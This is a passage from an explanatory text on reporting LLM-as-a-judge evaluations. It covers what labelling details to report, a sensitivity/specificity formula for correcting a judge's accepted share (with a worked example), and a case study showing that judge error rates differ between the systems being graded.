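- how the team sampled items for labelling, who labelled them, and how often the labellers disagreed
- the accuracy of each reading on disputed items, by task, with intervals and the number of comparisons tried
- the rule, whether the team chose it before or after seeing the labels, and its accuracy on held-out items
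- the share of items that went to a stronger judge or a person

Yang and colleagues add the correlation between repeated votes, since a vote count means little without it.

If the report gives a total, such as the share of acceptable answers, the labelled items can also correct it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula from medical testing:

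corrected share = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects. In the example, the reasoned verdict accepts 555 of the 600 acceptable answers and rejects 300 of the 400 unacceptable ones, so its sensitivity is 0.925 and its specificity is 0.75. If the judge then accepts 70% of 5,000 new answers, the corrected share of acceptable answers is 0.45 / 0.675, or 66.7%. The interval around this estimate has to include the uncertainty in both the labelled set and the new answers, and runs from about 63% to 70%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 68.7% to 71.3%, which excludes the corrected figure. The correction improves the estimate of the total without identifying which verdicts are wrong, so a team that needs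 only the total doesn't have to settle each dispute.

The correction can mislead when a team measures the judge's error rates on one system's answers and applies them to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two models. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In that case study, using one set of error rates for both models could produce a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order. A team comparing systems therefore needs labelled answers from each one.
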